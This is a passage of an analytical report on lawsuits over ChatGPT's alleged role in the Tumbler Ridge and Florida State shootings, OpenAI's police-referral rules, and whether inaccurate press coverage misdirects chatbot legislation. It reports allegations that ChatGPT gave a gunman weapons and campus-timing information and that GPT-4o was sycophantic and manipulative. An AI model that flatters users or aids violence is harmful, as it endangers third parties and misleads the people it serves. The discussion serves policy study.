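The allegation that public relations officials overruled the safety team has weaker support. One complaint alleges, on information and belief, that the decision was made by Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, "or by someone in his chain of command". The lawyers evidently didn't know who had decided. According to OPB, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. Internal messages should settle this if the case gets far enough for them to be disclosed.

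The public also doesn't know what ChatGPT wrote to her. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In November the company was trying to keep thousands of her messages with ChatGPT out of public view. The families accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting and of failing to warn anyone. Without the log, nobody outside the case can judge whether ChatGPT encouraged her, refused to help, or did both at different times.

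### When did the rule for telling the police change?

Under a rule OpenAI had before the shooting, human moderators reviewed threats to other people, and the company might contact the police if they found an imminent threat. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria for referring accounts. Reviewers no longer need to find that a user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The risk must still be "imminent and credible", but OpenAI accepts less explicit evidence of it. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

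The letter of 26 February says only that the change was made "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI for the date and reported that the company had not answered similar questions the day before. The change must have come after the June decision and before the letter. "Several months" suggests that it also came before the shooting on 10 February, so the shooting can't have caused it. If so, OpenAI already had a rule before the shooting under which it would have reported the attacker, but had not applied it to the attacker's account, which it had already banned.

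That would be a failure to review old cases, which a better threshold would not fix. Solomon seems to have recognised this, since in March he asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026). Osman also reports Solomon saying that chief executive Sam Altman had told him reassessments were already under way.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and referrals to local helplines. It made these promises within days of the meeting in Ottawa, and O'Leary wrote that the ministers had requested the police contacts. Accurate reporting therefore led to government pressure, which produced changes that mostly fit the known failures, since a ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT and the police had heard nothing from OpenAI.

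### A different failure at Florida State?

In the Florida State University case, the parties dispute whether OpenAI detected anything. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, alleges in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have alarmed "any thinking human", but that either ChatGPT failed to connect them or OpenAI never designed it to recognise the threat. She argues that such conversations should have gone to a human reviewer.

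If that is right, a looser rule for calling the police would have made no difference, because no reviewer had a case to refer. The safety summaries and the training on gradual risk fit this allegation much better. They came more than a year after the shooting, and OpenAI's tests suggest that in a single long conversation they help less with violence than with suicide.

Reports on ChatGPT's replies are more specific in the FSU case than in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026), state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about weapons and about when and where the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that these were factual answers, available from many public sources, and that ChatGPT had not encouraged any crime. Both accounts can be true, because a student might ask when the student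 union is busiest to avoid the queue, and the answer becomes dangerous only alongside the other questions.

Joshi's complaint also alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 that GPT-4o was sycophantic and manipulative. Sycophancy does little to explain why ChatGPT answered a factual question correctly. Sycophancy would matter if the full log showed ChatGPT approving of the gunman's grievances or plans, which OpenAI denies.

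Florida's lawsuit attributes the harm to another cause, OpenAI's misrepresentations and its careless introduction of ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs claims that, as a result, "mass shooters have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". False advertising might explain why a parent trusted ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain well why ChatGPT answered a gunman's questions. The state has also opened a criminal investigation. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August 2026.

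### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

OpenAI argues in both cases that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. In November 2026 it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits brought by victims' families, survivors, British Columbia's government and the local school district.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. McIntyre also reports that OpenAI claims free-speech protection for conversations with chatbots, like that for books and video games.

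The point about licences is strong if the judge reads the duty narrowly. But the duty exists because a therapist may be the only person who knows about a threat, and OpenAI was in a similar position once its reviewers had read the messages. However, a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger who may be writing fiction.

Free speech could be a better defence against a claim that ChatGPT advised a gunman than against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because it seems more relevant to what ChatGPT wrote than to what the company's staff did with the information. In the Florida case, a widow has told the court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Colin Doyle, a professor at Loyola Law School, told CBC News that American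 law is generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for other people's independent actions (LMU).

The two sides have also argued over where to hold the trial. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the cases heard in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health services and gun laws. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Each side has described part of the evidence, since the records in British Columbia may show what else contributed to the attack and the reviewers in California know why nobody called the police.

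### The price of more reports

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) against responding to an attack by lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. He reasoned that rules about what a chatbot may write affect the company's product, while reporting rules require the company to watch what its users write and could extend to email and cloud storage. Police might then investigate people over private messages that were never a threat.

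An example with invented numbers shows how many more harmless people could be reported to the police under a looser rule. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they report three of the ten and 1% of the others, about 100 people. Under a looser rule, they report seven of the ten and 5% of the others, about 500 people. The police then hear about four additional people who will attack someone and about 400 additional people who won't. Many would think that worthwhile if the police respond with a careful phone call, but fewer would if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

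Nobody can make this judgement without the real numbers. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for referring cases and how many they refer each year. O'Leary promised in the letter to work with the Canadian government on transparency about referrals. The yearly totals would also help show whether the looser criteria had changed anything, though they couldn't show how many attacks the reports had prevented.

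People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. Someone who wants help controlling violent thoughts could then miss advice to see a doctor. OpenAI has tried to limit this by referring users to the police only for risks to other people. Its September 2025 plan for teenagers made an exception for suicidal minors. The company would try to reach their parents, and might contact the authorities if it couldn't and the danger was imminent.

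### Did pressure favour the measures people can see?

Parental controls, age limits and police contacts are easier to announce, and easier for a minister or a parent to understand, than a change to the reward signal used in training. Public pressure might therefore push companies to favour these visible measures over changes to training.

OpenAI's record gives this only limited support. Within a week of the Raine lawsuit, it announced visible measures, but it also retrained the model, and it published more evidence for the retraining than for any other change. After Tumbler Ridge, its promises to Canada were mostly about detection and the police, and the only one about the model's replies was to direct people to local help. That emphasis was reasonable, because the obvious failure was that OpenAI had not called the police. Three months later, it published the work on gradual risk, which does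 change the model's replies.

Character.AI's case fits the expectation better, since its main response was to remove minors. But if the relationship itself is the danger, as the company suggested, removing minors is an appropriate remedy, however visible it is.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of putting up a façade of safety. But most of the examples they give predate the changes described here and don't show that the retraining was insincere.

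Outsiders can't easily test either view. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT has parental controls, but only OpenAI can compare its old and new models on its own set of difficult conversations. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Companies therefore have a reason to favour visible measures even without pressure from the press, because they can't easily get credit for training that nobody else can check.

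## Does inaccurate reporting misdirect policy, or do other causes explain it better?

Public pressure can push a company towards visible measures even when every news story about its chatbot is accurate. Press errors misdirect policy only if a reporter gets the mechanism of a harm wrong, a legislator or company adopts that account and chooses a remedy because of it, and the remedy doesn't address the actual cause.

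| Step | Evidence it needs | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter gets the mechanism wrong | The story, plus a chat log, experiment or company record that contradicts it or leaves it unsupported | Several retellings of the experiment with Pedro, the fictional taxi driver |
| Decision-makers adopt that account | The same claim in a hearing, bill analysis or company memo, dated after the story and traceable to it | California's analyses, which stated that a Belgian man came to believe his chatbot was a real person |
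| They choose a remedy because of it | Drafts or testimony showing that they would otherwise have chosen differently | None |
| The remedy misses the cause | Evidence of the real mechanism and of what the remedy changes | Non-human reminders for people whose delusions were about something else |

No case has all four. California comes closest, but its analysts may have introduced the error themselves, and legislators later cut back the reminders.

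Four things must happen for inaccurate reporting to misdirect policy, and any of them could easily fail to happen. To use invented figures, suppose that 30% of influential stories get the mechanism wrong, that decision-makers adopt the wrong account in 40% of those cases, that adopting it changes their choice of remedy 30% of the time, and that the new remedy misses the cause 80% of the time. Reporting errors would then misdirect policy after about 3% of influential stories (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8). Even a rare failure would matter if it produced a bad national law, but the existence of many inaccurate stories and many poorly aimed laws is not enough to show that the stories led to the laws.

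### How events become laws

Political scientists have studied for decades how explanations get into policy. Deborah Stone's article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", in Political Science Quarterly (1989), is about how people use stories to turn a bad situation into a political problem with someone to blame. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises her four kinds of cause: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent.

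A death linked to a chatbot could fit any of the four causal stories. In an accidental story, someone who was already ill happened to be using ChatGPT. In an intentional one, the company set out to make a child dependent. In a mechanical one, the program did what people trained it to do. In an inadvertent one, engineers rewarded replies that users liked, and the chatbot became flattering as a side effect. The evidence about GPT-4o best supports the inadvertent story, although some staff had seen the danger. In their letter to senators, the bereaved parents tell the intentional story.

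Stone later described political conflicts over causes as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". A senator may therefore prefer to explain a harm as intentional because that identifies a culprit, regardless of what newspapers have reported. Stone also wrote that causal theories in politics are neither right nor wrong, which suggests that correcting an explanation may not change a vote. The claim is too strong for chatbots, though, because a researcher with the right model can rerun a conversation and find that one explanation fails.

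John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) suggests why a remedy may have little to do with the event that prompted it. In passages collected in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon says problems and solutions develop largely separately. Specialists circulate proposals for years, revising and combining them. When a problem gets attention and the politics are favourable, a "policy window" opens briefly. Advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*.

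In both Illinois and California, the remedy came from people who had been thinking about a somewhat different problem. Social workers in Illinois already had a licensing bill before the state banned AI therapy, and California's reminders resemble a 2018 law on bots.

Thomas Birkland studied the events that open policy windows. In 1997 he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), with the harm concentrated in one place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. A mass shooting fits this definition, but a suicide linked to a chatbot fits it less well. Sewell Setzer's mother sued eight months after his death, and most of the public learned of the death through the lawsuit and its coverage. Lawyers and reporters therefore have more influence over how people first understand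 a chatbot death than a hurricane, which people nearby can see for themselves.

### The Columbine precedent

The 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado is a useful comparison because researchers have compared the content of news stories about it with activity in Congress. *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety* (Lawrence and Birkland, 2004) found that the news and Congress both concentrated on gun control but differed substantially over what else the shooting was an example of and what to do about it. Prominent politicians widened the gap by encouraging reporters to follow storylines that had little to do with the bills in Congress.

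The Columbine shooting received more attention than any other episode of school violence, yet *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (2009) found that it had a limited effect on the substance of policy. Schools mostly moved faster on policies and tools already available to them. If chatbot policy works the same way, a wrong explanation in the press would affect how soon a legislature acts more than what laws it passes.

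Coverage can still influence whom people blame. Using a poll about Columbine, Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001) found that how a question framed the shooting changed people's answers about blame, though the effect depended on their existing views and knowledge. Most politicians had a position on guns long before 1999, but few had one on preference training before 2025, so the press may be able to influence chatbot laws more than the Columbine case suggests.

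*The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006), a review of 19 studies, offers some support for the idea that inaccurate reporting misdirects policy. It suggests that coverage matters more when an issue is new, when people can't observe it for themselves, and when stories define the problem clearly and point to a solution. All three conditions can apply to chatbot harm. The third is a concern because a confident but wrong explanation may influence legislators more than an honest report that the cause isn't yet known.

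The review also gives a strong reason to doubt that reporting drives policy. Almost half of the studies found that the press strongly influenced political agendas, but all of those measured symbolic activity, such as what presidents talked about in public. Studies of legislation and spending found much less influence. Kingdon, who interviewed Washington insiders, concluded that examples of media importance were "fairly rare". He also observed that the press favours spectacular stories, which tend to come at the end of the policy process. Pedro's story also came late, reaching Illinois after the legislature's last vote.

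### Experiments on legislators

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes the field experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of stories in AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some received a story, some expert information, and others only basic information about the think tank. The stories included one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and one about competition between the United States and China. The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar.

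A story raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic email, about as much as expert information did, according to a summary in The Living Library. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the basic email, 13 would have responded to a story. LSE's blog article about the results, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that ethical harms were as engaging as economic competition, regardless of party.

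So a vivid case can win legislators' attention even on a technical subject. But the emails came from a think tank, not a newspaper, and clicks don't show how legislators would vote. The researchers also compared stories with facts, not accurate stories with inaccurate ones, so their result doesn't show whether a wrong explanation leads to a wrong remedy.

*Looking through a policy window*, a study of the US federal agenda on AI, found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting people to discuss social harms but only partly successful in influencing policy. The government added their concerns to a traditional strategy of promoting innovation.

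Reporters also don't supply all the explanations that appear in the press. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) classified 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 and politicians wrote 14. These counts don't measure influence, but they show that an error in a newspaper may come from an expert, a company or a campaigner.

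### Other explanations for a poor fit

The reuse of older laws probably explains misdirected policy better than any other single factor, at least in the federal bills that cover both chatbots and social media. A legislator can extend a time limit from social media to chatbots without any belief, accurate or not, about how chatbots work.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) counts twelve states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. None requires a mechanism for stopping the chatbot. It seems more likely that the states copied this pair of rules from one another than that each reached it independently after reading the same national news. California requires a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" (quoted in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025), and finding the same phrase in another state's law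 would be good evidence of copying. Utah's law on mental health chatbots also protects users' privacy and limits advertising. Those rules look more like ordinary consumer protection than a response to stories about suicide or delusion.

Lobbying by professionals and companies is also a well-supported explanation. Social workers called the Illinois ban their own initiative, and California legislators cut back the reminders after trade groups had opposed them, though that sequence doesn't prove that the trade groups caused the cut. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), which reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. But the social workers' influence was in writing a bill and finding a sponsor for it, which is different from persuading legislators with facts.

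Lawsuits could spread the same wrong explanation to both the press and legislators. Reporters repeat a complaint's allegation that a company acted deliberately, and the families who sued also speak to legislators directly. Senators who met the parents before voting on the GUARD Act could have adopted this explanation from them rather than from the press, although press coverage may have helped the families get the meeting.

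Free-speech law doesn't explain much about policy so far. It might push legislators away from rules about what a chatbot may write, and OpenAI already claims constitutional protection for conversations with ChatGPT, but legislators in several states have passed or proposed such rules anyway. Requiring a notice also carries legal risk, because it makes a company publish words it didn't choose. And not all legal scholars treat free speech as a reason to hold back. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), a law article whose evidence includes BBC and CNN reports on companion chatbots, finds an "urgent and compelling case" for regulation. To show that free-speech law changed a bill, researchers would need a legal memo or an amendment that gives it as the reason.

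Some policy choices are better explained by how easy a measure is to check than by inaccurate reporting. Even legislators who understood how the harm arises would have reason to prefer notices to rules on training. California's analysts gave a roughly correct account of sycophancy, and the legislature still enacted reminders. Companies also have an incentive to choose measures that are easy to check. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a paper on companion robots, reports that Character.AI added hourly warnings only after a teenager's suicide, and dismisses such steps as "lip-service". The order of events doesn't reveal the company's motive, but adding a warning was quicker than retraining the model.

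Secrecy about training and chat logs makes it harder to tell whether inaccurate reporting misdirects policy. Without the records, reporters and legislators both have to guess why a chatbot replied as it did. Inaccurate stories and poorly aimed laws would then tend to appear together even if no legislator read the stories. If secrecy is the shared cause, better journalism alone would do little to improve the laws, whereas releasing the records would improve both.

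Secrecy can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in spring 2025, months before California passed its law, yet the law has no rule on training. But legislators in New York and California did propose sycophancy bans, which suggests that public information about a mechanism can eventually influence legislation.

These explanations can be combined. Coverage of a death may determine when a legislature acts, the bill's text may come from an older law, and lobbyists may remove the parts that companies dislike. The press would then have influenced policy, but the quality of its technical explanations might have made little difference.

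### Objections to the hypothesis

Largely accurate accounts have also preceded weak remedies, as in California, so a remedy can miss the cause without any press error. Errors may still make things worse. To find out, we would need to know how often laws miss the cause after accurate stories and after inaccurate ones, and nobody has measured either rate. If laws missed the cause after 60% of accurate stories and 65% of inaccurate ones, correcting every story would make little difference. If the rate for accurate stories were only 20%, it could matter a great deal.

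A second difficulty is that a law may help without addressing the cause of the harm, as an age limit can. Researchers should therefore measure separately whether a law addresses the cause and whether it helps. A law that misses the cause would do more damage if it satisfied legislators and kept them from looking further. There is little sign of that in California, where legislators proposed a ban on excessive sycophancy after passing the reminder requirement.

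Early reporting also exposed things that companies had not disclosed, such as OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker and Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Both facts might have stayed hidden if reporters had waited until the full mechanism was known. This is a strong argument against requiring certainty before publication, but a weaker defence of technical errors, because neither story depended on a theory of why a model wrote a particular reply. Even a flawed story about a hidden danger may have done more good than harm, but to judge the harm done by its error, we should compare it with the same story without the error, rather than with no story.

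### How researchers could test it

Researchers could start by collecting news stories about chatbot harm, every version of every chatbot bill, and companies' announcements of product changes. Two people who don't know the hypothesis would record which mechanism each document gives or assumes, such as preference training, safeguards that weaken in long conversations, a persona or a faulty filter. They would also note whether a reporter asserts the cause or attributes the claim to a lawsuit. A separate group of specialists would judge which mechanism the evidence supported on the day of publication and which it supports now, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Making both judgments avoids faulting reporters for missing documents that companies released later.

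The next step is to put the evidence in order by date. If a bill contained the remedy before the story appeared, the story can't have suggested it, as the Illinois timeline shows. Unusual errors are especially useful for tracing influence because few people would make them independently. Explaining Pedro's advice as a hallucination is one such error, whereas many people could decide on their own that a chatbot is addictive. If the hallucination explanation appeared in a committee analysis, researchers could search earlier articles, complaints and testimony for its source.

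Comparing states would help separate the effect of coverage from national trends. Suppose that a particular wrong explanation spreads in some states' news outlets and hardly appears in others. Researchers could count the share of new chatbot provisions that target the wrongly blamed mechanism, before and after, in states with heavy coverage (H) and light coverage (L):

effect = (H_after − H_before) − (L_after − L_before)

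If the share rose from 10% to 30% in the heavy-coverage states and from 10% to 22% in the light-coverage states, the estimated effect would be eight percentage points. The other 12 points would reflect whatever affected both groups, such as copying or national news. The estimate is credible only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand.

Coverage and legislation may rise together without one causing the other, because a local death can increase both coverage and a legislator's interest. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, finds that state legislators respond to national politicians as well as their own constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. Party is a growing concern in such comparisons. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how AI policymaking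 in the United States lost its early bipartisan appearance. Party may affect coverage too, because Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasised different AI risks. A comparison of coverage and legislation across states should therefore match states by party control and recent local cases. It should also count bills with copied wording as one family, so that twelve near-identical laws aren't treated as twelve independent results.

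Researchers also should not use the number of reported incidents to measure harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. After Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, the AI Incident Database showed a rise in risk because media coverage had spiked, while motor vehicle department records showed the company's collisions falling almost to zero. The paper compared the six months before and after 17 such events and found no statistically significant effect for any of them. A study of a few chatbot stories could easily be just as inconclusive, which is a reason to study hundreds of bills and not only the few that became law.

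Company responses are harder to compare by state because companies usually release the same product everywhere. Researchers could instead compare a company named in a story with its competitors. If Meta changed its rules for teenagers two weeks after the Reuters investigation and similar companies changed nothing, the story probably contributed to the change. Internal records that come out in the lawsuits could show when work on a change began.

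None of this would fully establish why a legislator chose a remedy, but an experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could give legislative staff a short account of a harmful conversation with a fictional chatbot and randomly vary only the explanation for the chatbot's behavior. Half would read that the company had trained it on users' approval, and half that it had picked up bad advice from the internet. All of them would then rank the same remedies, including age limits, reminders, cleaner training data and tests for sycophancy. Because the chatbot is fictional, the experiment wouldn't misinform anyone about a real death. If both groups ranked age limits first and sycophancy tests last, the explanation would have made little difference to their rankings.
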